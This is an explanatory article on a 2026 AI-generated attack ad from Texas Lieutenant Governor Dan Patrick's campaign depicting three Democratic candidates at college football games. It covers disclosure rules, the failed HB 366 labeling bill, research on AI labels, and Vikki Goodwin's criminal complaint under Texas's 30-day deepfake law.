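# Dan Patrick's Labor Day 2026 AI deepfake ad mocking Texas Democrats

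## What the ad showed and which Democrats it depicted

Over Labor Day weekend 2026, the re-election campaign of Dan Patrick, the Republican lieutenant governor of Texas, posted a short video in which AI-generated likenesses of three Democratic candidates spoil three simulated college football games. The video depicted Vikki Goodwin, Patrick's opponent; Gina Hinojosa, who was running for governor; and James Talarico, who was running for the U.S. Senate. None of them took part in it. Goodwin filed a criminal complaint over the campaign's AI videos, and the campaign replied that the material was an obvious parody.

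The everyday word for such material is "deepfake", which means AI-made or AI-altered video, images or sound in which a real person appears to do or say something they didn't. Texas law defines the term more narrowly. The football ad was also an attack ad, since its main purpose was to damage the people it depicted.

### The office and the candidates

As lieutenant governor of Texas, Patrick has more power than his counterparts in many other states, who have little to do unless the governor leaves. Texas voters elect the lieutenant governor separately from the governor, and the winner presides over the state Senate and decides which committee receives each bill. A bill that goes to no committee dies, as HB 366, a bill on AI in political advertising, did after passing the Texas House. The Dallas Observer reported that it never got a committee assignment in the Senate. The lieutenant governor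 also has significant influence over how much state money public universities receive, as Priest pointed out in *Texas college football brands used in Dan Patrick’s AI campaign ad* (2026), an article for the Texas Tribune. The ad is set at three of those universities.

The ad, a football comedy about taxes, was in character for Patrick, who had held the office since 2015. More than 40 years ago he was a sportscaster at the Houston station KHOU, where, according to The Texas Tribune (2025), he wore a large cowboy hat and painted himself blue on air to support the Houston Oilers, then the city's professional football team. In office, he once piled $1 million on a table to protest state spending, and he waved handfuls of $100 bills in a television interview to promote a property-tax cut.

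Goodwin, a state representative from Austin, was the only one of the three running against Patrick. Hinojosa, also an Austin legislator, was the Democratic nominee for governor. Talarico, a state representative with a seminary background, faced the Republican attorney general, Ken Paxton, in the Senate race. The post's caption linked the other two to Goodwin with the phrase "the failed playbook Goodwin and her socialist squad have for Texas." "Squad" probably refers to the nickname of a group of left-wing Democrats in the U.S. House that includes Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

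### Three games, three jokes

Each scene puts a disapproving Democrat in the middle of a ritual that one school's fans cherish. Most of the details come from two press accounts, one by the San Antonio Current, a local alternative newspaper, and the other by Priest. Priest's account survives at greater length in The Gilmer Mirror's reprint, *Texas universities limit their brands in political ads* (2026). Neither account is a transcript, and each includes details that the other omits.

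The first game is a Longhorns game at the University of Texas, where the fake Goodwin sits thinking up taxes and writing them down. The San Antonio Current listed a soda tax, a brisket tax, a happiness tax and a "nostalgia surcharge"; The Gilmer Mirror also listed a tax on Longhorn merchandise. When the crowd starts chanting "Texas," she objects that "They should be chanting taxes instead!" Walker (2026), in the Axios article *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*, describes the fake Goodwin wearing a shirt that reads "taxes" in place of "Texas."

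The ad repeats an old Republican charge that Democrats will tax anything. The charge has particular force in Texas, which has no personal income tax, and it suited Patrick, who had campaigned on cutting property taxes. Some of the taxes in the ad are more realistic than others. Several American cities tax sugary drinks, and conservatives often criticize soda taxes, but the tax on happiness is made up. Brisket is on the list because it is central to Texas barbecue and taxing it would offend many Texans. Goodwin responded in a Facebook video, saying, according to The Gilmer Mirror's summary, that Patrick couldn't win an argument about her real record and so had used AI to invent statements for her.

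The ad then moves to Texas Tech in Lubbock, home of the Red Raiders. Before home games, a student in a mask and cape, known as the Masked Rider, gallops a black horse across the field. Fans greet the team and one another with the "Guns Up" sign, a raised hand shaped like a pistol, with the index finger out and the thumb up. The fake Hinojosa demands to see gun permits from the rider and the fans making the sign.

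Republicans often accuse Democrats of wanting to regulate guns out of ordinary life, and the scene exaggerates that accusation by extending it to a hand gesture. Since 2021, Texas has let most adults who may legally own a handgun carry it in public without a license, so the fake Hinojosa is asking football fans for a permit that most of them would not need to carry a real pistol.

The last stop is Texas A&M, whose teams are the Aggies. The "12th Man" there is the crowd, especially the students, who stand throughout the game to show they are ready to help the eleven players on the field. The custom dates to a game in January 1922, when injuries had thinned the A&M team. A student, E. King Gill, came down from the stands, put on a uniform and waited on the sideline in case the coach needed him, but he never had to play. The fake Talarico breaks the custom by sitting while everyone around him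 stands. He eats tofu and calls the tradition "so gendered" because of the word "man."

Tofu is a stock joke about vegetarian city liberals, and it works well at a school that began as an agricultural college in the country's leading cattle state. The complaint about gender had more history, since other groups had already spent months using AI to link Talarico to that theme. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organization, described two such ads by Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit. In one, a lifelike Talarico in a costume resembling Julie Andrews's in "The Sound of Music" sings a reworked "My Favorite Things" about changing children's gender. In the other, he is a disheveled street preacher with a sign around his neck reading "God is nonbinary." Viewers who had seen those ads would have needed no explanation of "so gendered," while others might have taken it as a fairly mild joke about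 campus language.

### How a video generator produces a likeness

Patrick's campaign has not said what software it used, but developers generally build video generators by adding random visual noise to an enormous number of captioned clips and training a neural network to remove it. The network learns how faces, crowds and stadium lights look and move. To make a new clip, the generator starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, while a written prompt steers each step toward the scene the user wants. A prompt such as "a woman in the stands writes in a notebook" produces an arbitrary woman. To get a particular woman, the user adds photographs or frames from existing footage. The software turns these into a numerical description of her face and build, which steers each step along with the prompt. For a closer match, the user can instead train the generator a little further on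 pictures of that person.

Voice cloning works in a similar way. A program extracts the pitch, timbre and accent from a recording, sometimes only seconds long, and can then speak any script in a voice close to the original. Some generators create picture and speech together; otherwise a separate program adjusts the lips to match. Candidates are easy to fake because many of their speeches, interviews and debates are online, filmed from several angles in good light. A news report carried by the California television station KEYT in March 2026 attributed the spread of fakes in that year's campaigns to rapid improvements in the technology, which had made fake videos more convincing and easier to create. Staging the football ad without AI would have required lookalike actors, costumes, a horse and three stadiums full of extras.

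### Posting, reach and authorship

According to Priest, Patrick posted the 50-second ad to X on Saturday, September 5, two days before Labor Day. X is the only platform anyone has named. The San Antonio Current wrote that the ad went up on Patrick's "social media accounts" but did not list them.

The Gilmer Mirror reported that the post on X had more than 907,000 views by Friday, September 11. That is a large number for a state race, but X adds a view each time the post appears on a user's screen, so the figure includes people who scrolled past and some people more than once. It is unknown how many Texans watched the full 50-second ad.

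It is unclear whether the campaign also paid to show the ad on television or online. Neither Priest nor the Current mentions a paid run. Walker wrote that the campaign "ran" the ads, but journalists use that verb for both free posts and paid airtime.

The ad names Patrick's campaign as its sponsor, which identifies who paid for it but not who wrote the script, who operated the generator or whether an outside firm did both. Allen Blakemore, a campaign spokesman, said the material was "produced to entertain" but did not say by whom. There is much less doubt that AI made the pictures. Priest wrote that the ad "appears to be" AI-generated, while the Current and Walker stated it as fact. Blakemore's defense of the material as parody also suggests that the footage isn't genuine.

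### The second ad

By late September, news coverage described two ads rather than one. Zach Leggio of the Texas Tribune wrote that Patrick's campaign had released two ads with AI-generated videos of Goodwin, in an article Raw Story reprinted as *Hardline Republican hit with police report over deepfaked campaign ads* (2026). *Criminal complaint filed against Texas Lt. Governor Dan Patrick* (Freemon and Dial, 2026), from the Dallas station Fox 4, also described a complaint over "two AI attack ads."

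The football ad was very probably one of the pair. Leggio did not say what either ad showed, but Walker, writing about the same complaint, reported that the fake Goodwin appeared at a football game and that the campaign later removed the ads.

It is unclear what the second ad showed. It was probably not the August ad in which Patrick first named Goodwin, because that ad, going by The Gilmer Mirror's description, appears to contain archival footage of her and no AI likeness. The same article, dated September 14, reviews Patrick's use of AI in ads since June and mentions no other AI likeness of her. That is weak evidence that the second ad came out between that article and the complaint on September 19. The second ad may also have been another football video. Walker used the plural, "ads," for the scene at the game, and neither of the earlier descriptions of the football ad mentions the "taxes"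 shirt. Priest and the Current may have left the shirt out, or it may belong to a second video with the same setting and pun.

### Timeline

The dates below are all in 2026.

- June: Patrick begins posting AI ads, many of them aimed at Talarico.
- August: Patrick names Goodwin in an ad for the first time, apparently with archival footage.
- September 5: Patrick posts the football ad on X.
- September 8: Goodwin responds in a Facebook video.
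- About September 10: The San Antonio Current describes the ad scene by scene and quotes Goodwin, who says of her own campaign, "I don't really need to lie."
- September 14: The Texas Tribune reports on the ad's use of the three universities' football traditions.
- September 19: Goodwin files her complaint with the Travis County Sheriff's Office. Both AI videos of her are still public.
- September 20: The videos come down from Patrick's X account, according to Goodwin's communications director, Sophia Mirto.
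- October 19: In-person early voting begins.
- November 3: Election Day.

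## Whether the ad disclosed its use of AI, and whether it had to

The football ad very probably carried no notice, in or beside it, that AI had made or altered its content. Texas law didn't require one. A bill that would have required such a notice passed the Texas House in 2025 but died in the Senate, where Patrick presided.

### What the ad disclosed

The best evidence on disclosure is Priest's article, as The Gilmer Mirror reprinted it. According to Priest, the ad has a sponsor line for Patrick's campaign but includes nothing about whether AI made it. The caption on X, which the article quotes, doesn't mention AI either, and the San Antonio Current described the ad scene by scene without mentioning a label.

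Priest also said the ad "appears to be" AI-generated, probably out of ordinary caution because the campaign hadn't confirmed it. That wording is consistent with the ad having no AI label, since a label would have let Priest state the point as fact, but it doesn't prove this by itself.

A little uncertainty remains about whether the football ad had a label. Some AI ads in the same election year carried marks so faint that a reporter could overlook them, and the football ad became harder to check after the videos were removed from Patrick's X account on September 20. It is also unclear whether the second AI ad featuring Goodwin had a label.

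The ad's sponsor line, which identifies who paid for it, is no substitute for an AI label because an ad filmed with lookalike actors would carry the same line. Platforms can also add their own labels to posts, but none of the press accounts mentions a label from X.

### What the rules required in September 2026

Texas required only one of these disclosures, the sponsor line. The state's only law aimed at political deepfakes, from 2019, makes certain deceptive videos a crime within 30 days of an election, and Patrick posted the football ad 59 days before the election. The law doesn't require a label at any time.

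News coverage of the rules was sometimes imprecise. The San Antonio Current wrote that no laws regulated AI in political ads, which overlooks the 2019 law. The summary of KWBU's *Texans grapple with AI campaign ads, and what they say about candidates* (2026) described AI-generated political ads as legal in Texas except in the last 30 days before an election. The law is narrower than that, because an AI ad that deceives no one is legal in those 30 days too.

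Many other states had gone further. By June 2026, more than 30 had passed laws on AI-generated media in political ads. The most common kind requires a label, as in New Mexico and Mississippi.

No federal rule required the ad to disclose its use of AI. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission proposed that radio and television stations announce when a political ad contained AI-generated material, but the proposal wouldn't have covered a post on X. The Federal Election Commission, which oversees federal campaigns and not races for lieutenant governor, decided the same year against writing rules specific to AI.

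Since January 2024, Meta has required anyone who buys a political ad on Facebook or Instagram to disclose realistic AI-made footage of a real person doing or saying something they didn't, and Meta then adds a notice to the ad. That rule would have covered the football ad if Patrick's campaign had paid to run it there, but no one has reported that it did. X's looser policy, as it stood in 2025, let the platform label or remove manipulated media that was likely to deceive people and cause harm, with an exception for satire that didn't confuse viewers about what was real. It didn't require campaigns to label every AI video they posted.

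### The mailer behind House Bill 366

Dade Phelan, the Beaumont Republican who proposed the Texas bill that would have required a label, had been a target of fake campaign material himself. In April 2024, when he was speaker of the Texas House and fighting to keep his seat in a Republican primary, voters in his district received a mailer that showed him in an intimate hug with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the U.S. House. According to The Texas Tribune's *False ad depicting Dade Phelan with Nancy Pelosi could inspire new anti-deepfake* (2024), the picture was apparently a remake of one in which Pelosi hugged Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats. The political committee Club for Growth Action paid for the mailer.

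Within days, election lawyer Andrew Cates raised the mailer at a House committee hearing on AI and told members, "It's not against the law here." The 2019 law covers only video, so it did not apply to a faked photograph on paper, however misleading. The club's president, David McIntosh, treated the mailer as humor and told the conservative outlet Texas Scorecard that Phelan was "still a joke" to Texas conservatives. The outlet, which opposed Phelan's bill, said the image was meant to highlight campaign money Phelan had received from a political committee that also backed Pelosi.

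Phelan survived the primary and wrote House Bill 366 for the 2025 session. Besides the mailer, he cited Donald Trump's endorsement of his opponent in making the case for the bill. The endorsement was real, but he recalled in The Texas Tribune's *With AI on the rise, Texas House passes bill requiring more transparency* (2025) that some voters had seen so many fakes that they refused to believe it. His example supports a less familiar argument for labels, which is that fakes give people a reason to dismiss things that are true. In this case, the confusion probably helped Phelan.

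### What the bill required

Under Phelan's *H.B. No. 366*, nobody covered by the bill could knowingly publish political advertising that showed a candidate's or officeholder's "appearance, speech, or conduct that did not occur in reality," with the intent to influence an election, unless the ad disclosed that fact. The bill mentioned generative AI as an example but applied equally to a picture altered by hand. It exempted changes to brightness, contrast, color and other superficial qualities.

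The notice would have had to indicate that the scene never happened, so the words "AI-generated" alone would not have been enough. The Texas Ethics Commission, which enforces the state's campaign-finance rules, would have set the notice's font, size and color, and would have had to keep them consistent with other disclosures on political ads. If the commission had modeled the notice on the sponsor line, it might have been small.

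The bill covered every candidate, officeholder and political committee, whatever they spent, as well as anyone else who spent more than $100 on political advertising in a reporting period or who took payment to publish such an ad. A candidate's free post on X would therefore have counted. Both The Texas Tribune and FOX 4's *Political ad transparency bill passes Texas House* (2025) gave the mistaken impression that the bill covered candidates only if they also spent more than $100 on political advertising.

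If the bill had become law on September 1, 2025, as planned, the football ad would almost certainly have needed a notice. Patrick was a candidate, his campaign posted the ad to influence an election, and none of the three Democrats did what it shows them doing. X would have faced no penalty, because the bill protected online platforms, internet providers, broadcasters and billboard owners from liability for other people's ads.

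A violation would have been a Class A misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in jail, a fine of up to $4,000, or both. Phelan questioned at a committee hearing whether that was enough, saying people willing to fake an ad "don't care about a $500 slap on the wrist."

### The free-speech objections

Opponents, most of them hardline conservatives, objected mainly to the threat of jail. During the House debate, Republican Representative Shelley Luther asked whether someone could go to jail for a year over a cartoon. Phelan didn't dispute the penalty and answered, according to Texas Scorecard, "All you have to do is disclose it." Nate Schatzline, another Republican, predicted that officials would abuse the bill to jail people for political speech, and fellow Republican Andy Hopper argued that Texas voters were informed enough to judge ads without a "nanny state police force."

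Mitch Little, a Republican representative, raised a more technical objection. He warned that the $100 threshold could apply to grassroots activists whose spending had nothing to do with the meme in question. That was a fair reading, since someone who spent $150 on yard signs and then posted an altered picture of a candidate for free might have needed a disclosure. An earlier draft was even broader. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis C.S.H.B. 366* shows that the committee added the threshold and the requirements that a person act knowingly and intend to influence an election. Critics replied that nearly all campaign speech is meant to influence an election, so the intent requirement would protect hardly anyone.

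Phelan told the committee that the bill had nothing to do with X or Facebook, saying, "If you like your memes, you can keep your memes." James Tinley, the Ethics Commission's general counsel, then testified that some social media posts could fall under it. The bill's text supports Tinley, since it contains no exception for online posts.

Supporters of the bill disagreed about how to handle satire. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, suggested exempting it and replacing the bill's criminal penalties with civil ones. Cates preferred to leave satire to the courts, arguing that every exemption creates a loophole. The House passed a version without a satire exemption, so calling an ad an obvious parody, as Patrick's campaign later did, wouldn't have removed the duty to label it.

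After the session, Texas Scorecard warned of overreach by citing a real case. Hood County authorities had arrested Kolton Krottinger, a local activist, over a satirical post that appeared to impersonate another activist, and the case was soon dismissed. The arrest shows that officials can overreach against political jokes. But Phelan's bill, HB 366, never took effect, so the arrest must have rested on some other law and is only indirect evidence of how officials would have used the bill.

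The arguments about amateurs are weak objections to a rule for statewide campaigns, which already employ people to comply with election law. A narrower bill covering only candidates and political committees would have avoided most of those arguments and still covered the football ad.

### Two bills, two chambers

The House passed HB 366 on April 30, 2025, by 102 votes to 40. The chamber had only 62 Democrats, so at least 40 Republicans must have voted for the bill. The Senate received it the same day. BillTrack50's legislative tracking page, *TX HB366* (2025), lists no further action before the session ended on June 2.

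There is no public evidence of why Patrick never sent the bill to a committee. The Senate wasn't opposed to regulating deepfakes in general, since in March it had unanimously passed its own bill, sponsored by Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, and Lois Kolkhorst, a Republican. Patrick had also asked lawmakers in 2024 to tackle deepfakes that simulate child pornography, as the San Antonio Current noted. The House likewise took no action on the Senate's bill after referring it to its Elections Committee on April 9, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 893* (2025). Nothing connects the death of HB 366 to ads that Patrick's campaign posted more than a year later.

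Phelan's bill required disclosure, while Johnson and Kolkhorst's *S.B. No. 893* expanded the 2019 law's ban on deceptive material and dropped its 30-day limit.

| | HB 366, passed by the House | SB 893, passed by the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Material covered | Images, audio and video of candidates or officeholders that did not occur in reality | Deepfake video and audio, and altered images |
| Intent required | To influence an election | To deceive, and to injure a candidate or influence an election |
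| Satire | No exemption | Exempt if a reasonable viewer or listener would recognize it |
| Effect of a label | Makes the ad legal | A defense for still images only |
| Offense | Class A misdemeanor | Class A for video and audio, Class B for images |

The Senate's bill might have helped Goodwin more than Phelan's HB 366 would have in one respect, because it let a person depicted in an illegal deepfake ask a court to block further violations. But unlike HB 366, it would have covered the football ad only if the campaign had meant to deceive viewers and a reasonable viewer wouldn't have recognized the ad as satire.

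Phelan tried again on July 21, 2025, when he filed *H.B. No. 142* for a special session. The bill repeated the text of HB 366 with a new effective date. Open States' *HB 142* (2025) lists no action after the filing. The bill was unlikely to pass because the governor sets the agenda of a special session in Texas.

The next regular session begins in January 2027 under different leadership. Democrats will control the House and Republicans the Senate (Cobler, 2026, *Bill filing begins for a divided 2027 Texas Legislature*). Goodwin, who beat Patrick on November 3, will preside over the Senate. Lawmakers filed more than 1,200 bills on the first day, November 9 (Ardary, 2026, *Texas lawmakers waste no time filing bills for upcoming session*). It is unclear whether any of them would revive the label requirement, and members can file most kinds of bill until March.

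### An ad that did carry a label

Some Republican campaigns labeled their AI ads even though no Texas law required it. Ken Paxton's campaign, for example, put an AI disclaimer on a primary ad that showed his rival John Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat. The disclaimer came at the end of the video (The Texas Tribune, 2026), so anyone who scrolled away early would have missed it. The unnatural movements and faceless people in the background were probably a better clue that the video was AI-generated.

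The closest comparison with the football ad is a video that the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's Senate campaign arm, released in March 2026. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) described a computer-altered Talarico who seems to speak into the camera in front of a Texas flag. Unlike the football ad, the NRSC video had the words "AI generated" on the picture.

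Robert Weissman is co-president of Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for limits on political deepfakes. In *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections*, he called the mark "all but invisible" and compared it to an admission of wrongdoing. Weissman had a cause to promote, but his description fits the committee's earlier work. In October 2025 the NRSC released a fake video of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, with a mark that WUFT (2025), a Florida public broadcaster, described as small and transparent. The committee's press release nonetheless advertised that the video included an AI disclaimer.

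It is unclear how long the mark on the Talarico video stayed on screen. Even if a mark is visible throughout, viewers may miss it on a phone, where the corner of the picture is a few millimeters wide and they are watching the speaker's face. A law that requires a label without setting its size may therefore produce a mark like the NRSC's. HB 366 left the size to the Ethics Commission, so much of the bill's practical effect would have depended on a rule that was never written.

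### What labels do to viewers

Scott Babwah Brennen, who studies technology policy at New York University, doubts that AI-specific laws make much difference. One reason, he told Michigan Public (2026), is that voters typically don't notice disclaimers in ads. He would rather lawmakers regulate deceptive content regardless of the technology used to make it.

In a 2024 online experiment, Brennen and his colleagues showed people political ads from invented candidates. Some of the ads carried AI labels based on the wording in Michigan's and Florida's laws. Michigan's wording, like the notice in HB 366, states that the speech or conduct in the ad did not occur. Many participants didn't notice the labels, but the labels still made people think worse of the candidate behind the ad. Labels on attack ads hurt the attacker, not the target.

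If that result holds in real campaigns, a candidate who voluntarily labels an AI attack ad is at a disadvantage against a rival who doesn't. This is a good argument for making labels compulsory, though it doesn't show why Patrick's campaign left one off. The effect could also be smaller for a politician like Patrick, since most voters had formed an opinion of him long before the ad, while the participants knew the invented candidates only from what they had just watched.

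Even when viewers notice a label, it may not undo the video's influence. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, psychologists at the University of Bristol, tested this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026). In three experiments with fewer than 700 people in total, participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and some first read a warning that the video was fake. The video still influenced judgments of the person's guilt, even among participants who believed the warning. A confession is a much more serious claim than a joke about a brisket tax, so the size of the effect may be different for the football ad. But the ad might influence viewers in a similar way, since someone can know that Goodwin never proposed the tax and still come away thinking she would.

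Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found something similar for written arguments in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some participants were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their minds or how accurate they thought the message was. This is weaker evidence about the football ad than the Bristol experiments are, because a label on a deepfake tells viewers that the event itself is false, while participants in this study had little reason to discount a sound argument because a machine wrote it.

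## The Texas deepfake law and Goodwin's criminal complaint

Goodwin's complaint probably fails on timing. The 2019 law applies only within 30 days of an election, and the videos were gone from Patrick's X account more than six weeks before Election Day. A Texas court would probably count from Election Day, not from the start of voting as Goodwin did. No one has reported a charge, or a decision by the sheriff or a prosecutor about whether to bring one.

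### What the law prohibits

The law consists of two short subsections in section 255.004 of the Texas Legislature's *Election Code*. Lawmakers added them through Senate Bill 751, which passed the state Senate while Patrick presided over it, and they took effect on September 1, 2019. The San Antonio Current's early article on the football ad did not mention the law. Later the same month, the Current's *Candidate Vikki Goodwin reports Lt. Gov. Dan Patrick to law enforcement* (Koithan, 2026) reported that Goodwin had accused Patrick of violating it.

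The law doesn't mention AI. It applies to a "deep fake video," which must be "created with the intent to deceive" and must seem to show a real person doing something that never happened. Someone could make one with ordinary editing software or a convincing impersonator. To get a conviction, a prosecutor would have to prove all of these points:

- The defendant created a video that appears to show a real person doing something that never happened.
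- The video's creator intended it to deceive.
- The defendant caused its publication or distribution.
- The publication or distribution came within 30 days of an election.
- The defendant intended to injure a candidate or to influence the result of an election.

The statute requires every element of the offense but allows alternatives for two of them. Either publishing or distributing the video satisfies one, and intent either to injure a candidate or to influence the result satisfies the other.

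Some of these points would be easy to prove against the football ad. Nearly every campaign ad aims to influence the result, and this one plainly shows a real person, Goodwin, taking notes on new taxes in the stands, which never happened. Intent to deceive would be much harder to prove. It is part of the definition, so a lifelike fake made without it isn't a deepfake under Texas law. Patrick's campaign disputes this element when it calls the ads parody.

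The crime also requires both creating a video and causing its publication. A voter who reposted someone else's deepfake in late October would not commit it. A campaign that bought a finished video from an outside firm might not either, and Patrick's campaign hasn't said who made the football ad. Talarico tried to close that gap in 2025 with *H.B. No. 2795*, an unsuccessful bill that covered anyone who "causes to be created" a deepfake. The gap may be small even without the bill, since Texas's general criminal law can hold people responsible for crimes they direct others to commit.

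A violation is a Class A misdemeanor, as it would have been under House Bill 366, punishable by up to a year in jail. *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*, a CNN article by Dale, described the law as one of the country's strictest on political deepfakes, despite its short window. A prominent AI label would make intent to deceive much harder to prove, but it isn't a guaranteed defense.

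### The affidavit and the removal of the videos

Goodwin filed her complaint with the Travis County Sheriff's Office on Saturday, September 19, with a sworn affidavit. *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads* (Leggio, 2026) quoted the affidavit's main passages. "I did not personally do or say the things depicted in the video," Goodwin swore, adding that the "person" in it only appeared to be her. Her account closely fits the statute's definition, and nobody disputes it.

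Her description of Patrick's intent fits the statute less well. Goodwin swore that Patrick's purpose in posting the video was to deceive Texans, hurt a candidate "or influence the result of an election." On that wording, an honest ad would qualify if Patrick hoped it would win votes. The statute requires intent to deceive, along with intent either to hurt a candidate or to influence an election's result. A person must also have that intent when creating the video, but Goodwin's affidavit describes Patrick's intent in posting it. In the passages Leggio quoted, Goodwin does not accuse Patrick of making the video or having it made.

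These faults wouldn't have defeated the complaint, because an affidavit gives investigators a reason to look into something, and a prosecutor would write the actual charge. But the prosecutor couldn't have made a complete case by copying Goodwin's sworn statement.

After the videos came down on September 20, Goodwin's communications director, Sophia Mirto, told Leggio that the removal "seems like an admission of guilt" and that Patrick "still broke the law." Patrick's spokesman, Allen Blakemore, told the New York Times that the campaign had not published or distributed the videos within 30 days of the election. Blakemore didn't explain the removal in the comments Leggio quoted.

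The timing suggests that the complaint prompted the removal, but the removal is weak evidence of guilt. Even a campaign that was sure its ads were legal had good reason to delete them before October, when leaving them up would have strengthened Goodwin's case. Campaigns also delete lawful posts to end an embarrassing story. Mirto was right that deleting a video doesn't undo an offense, but that leaves open whether anyone had committed one by September 20.

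### Counting the 30 days

Patrick posted the football ad on September 5, two days before Labor Day and 59 days before Election Day. Goodwin filed her complaint 45 days before Election Day. If the law's 30-day window is counted back from November 3, it opened on October 4, two weeks after the videos came down, and the complaint fails regardless of the campaign's intent.

Goodwin counted the law's 30-day window from the start of voting. According to Leggio, she argued that the posts broke the law because in-person early voting began on October 19 and mail ballots were about to go out. She filed on September 19, which was the first day of the window if "election" means the start of in-person early voting. It is unclear whether she chose the date for that reason.

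Even then, Patrick posted the football ad two weeks too early for the posting itself to break the law, so Goodwin would also have to show that leaving it online was an offense. Counting from the first mail ballots would avoid that problem, because federal law requires states to send requested ballots to military and overseas voters at least 45 days before a federal election. In 2026 that deadline was also September 19.

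| If the "election" starts with | The window opens on | Posting the ad on September 5 | Leaving it online on September 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election Day, November 3 | October 4 | Too early, by 29 days | Too early, by 15 days |
| In-person early voting, October 19 | September 19 | Too early, by 14 days | Inside the window |
| The deadline for military and overseas ballots, September 19 | August 20 | Inside the window | Inside the window |

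The second ad's posting date is unknown, but it was online by September 19, so it was also posted outside the window if the window is counted from Election Day.

### What "election" means

The general provisions of the Texas Election Code define "candidate" for the part of the code that contains the 2019 law, but they don't define "election," so a court would start with that word's ordinary meaning.

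That meaning was central to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Watson v. Republican National Committee* (2026), a case about whether Mississippi could count absentee ballots mailed by Election Day but received up to five business days later. Five of the nine justices held that it could. In her majority opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett treated an election as the voters' choice of a candidate, made "when voting is complete." Voting in Texas wasn't complete until November 3, so this reading favors Patrick.

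The opinion also gives Goodwin some support. It treats voting as the core of an election, and one dictionary it quotes defines "election" as the "act or process" of choosing someone for office. Texans who voted on October 19 were taking part in that process. But the decision doesn't bind a Texas court interpreting a Texas criminal law. The U.S. Supreme Court was interpreting federal laws that set a date for federal elections, and the challengers hadn't objected to early voting.

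An older case, *Voting Integrity Project v. Bomer* (2000), is more relevant. Opponents of early voting in Texas argued that it let the state hold federal elections before the day Congress had chosen. The federal appeals court that covers Texas disagreed, because early ballots don't settle the result before Election Day. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the idea that an election takes place when early voting opens.

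An older section of the same chapter as the 2019 law also supports reading "election" as Election Day. It limits what radio and television stations may charge for political ads during the 60 days "preceding a general or special election." Federal broadcasting law has a matching 60-day rule, which explicitly counts from the date of the election. It would be odd for "election" to mean Election Day in the section on advertising rates but the first day of early voting in the section on deepfakes.

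Lawmakers have also written as if the deepfake window ended on a single day. In 2023 the Texas Senate passed a bill that would have replaced the 30-day limit with a period "beginning 90 days before the date of the election" and ending on that date. The football ad would have fallen about a month inside that period. The bill never became law, and senators' views in 2023 are only modest evidence of what the 2019 law means.

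Goodwin's best argument is that a law meant to keep fakes away from voters should account for when they vote, and most Texans who vote do so before Election Day. But counting from November 3 still protects early voters, because the window opens 15 days before in-person early voting and stays open throughout it. The least protected voters are the far smaller number who receive a mail ballot in September and return it immediately.

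If a judge still found the word ambiguous, a 2015 Texas statute would require the court to read it in Patrick's favor. That statute applies to criminal laws outside the Penal Code and the state's main drug law, and the 2019 law is in the Election Code.

### Whether leaving a post online counts

The law makes it a crime to create a deepfake and cause it "to be published or distributed within 30 days of an election." This could mean that the person must act during the window, such as by posting the video, or only that the publication or distribution must happen then, even if the person set it in motion earlier. The second reading makes some sense, since a campaign shouldn't escape liability for a deepfake that runs in late October just because it booked the airtime in September.

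A post on X is somewhat like that booking, because the campaign uploads the video once and the platform keeps delivering it to people for as long as it stays up. "Distributed" describes that fairly well, so Goodwin's argument is stronger on this point than on the meaning of "election."

There are also good arguments that leaving a video up doesn't violate the 2019 law. The section of Texas code that requires a sponsor line forbids anyone to "continue to use" an ad that they know lacks one. Lawmakers clearly knew how to prohibit leaving an ad in circulation, but they didn't use those words for deepfakes. The code's definition of political advertising likewise includes anything that "appears" on a website, a word that would easily cover an old post. Texas criminal law also generally punishes a failure to act only when a law creates a duty to act, and nothing in the 2019 law requires anyone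 to take a video down.

A similar problem arose in libel law in *Nationwide Bi-Weekly Administration v. Belo* (2007), in which a company sued over an article on the Dallas Morning News website. The federal appeals court predicted that Texas courts would treat an online article as published once, when it first appears, and not again every day it remains available. That rule exists to stop the deadline for lawsuits from restarting forever. Since this has little to do with protecting voters, a court could reasonably decline to extend the rule to deepfakes.

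Whether leaving a video up counts as distribution is a closer question than the meaning of "election," but the answer probably wouldn't help Goodwin. If the law's window is measured from Election Day, the videos came down before it opened, and the question doesn't matter. It would matter a great deal to a campaign that posted a deepfake in September and left it up through November 3.

Several lawmakers have tried to remove the 30-day window. González's *H.B. No. 401*, proposed in 2025, would simply have deleted the words "within 30 days of an election." Talarico's bill from the same year would have deleted them too, and would have moved the intent to deceive from the definition to the list of things a prosecutor must prove about the defendant. If either bill had passed, Patrick's campaign would have lost its best defense and had to rely on its claim that the ads were parody.

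### One ad with state and federal targets

Goodwin and Hinojosa were running for state offices, while Talarico was running for the U.S. Senate. According to FOX 26 Houston's *Cornyn campaign targets Paxton with AI-generated ‘Love Shack’ parody ad*, the deepfake law covers state races but not federal ones. The article was about an ad from Senator John Cornyn's campaign that showed an AI-generated Ken Paxton driving around with two women labeled as mistresses. Cornyn and Paxton were both running for the U.S. Senate, so the article's short description of the law was adequate for that ad.

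The relevant part of the Texas code "does not apply to a candidate for an office of the federal government." Read literally, this exempts federal candidates, not every ad that mentions a federal race. Patrick was running for state office, so the exemption didn't cover him for the football ad.

It is less clear whether Talarico could count as the "candidate" whom an illegal deepfake injures. A court might read the exemption as excluding federal candidates from the law both as defendants and as victims. Federal campaign-finance law could also hinder a prosecution, because it overrides some state rules on federal elections. An ad showing only Talarico would therefore have been difficult to prosecute in Texas, even in late October.

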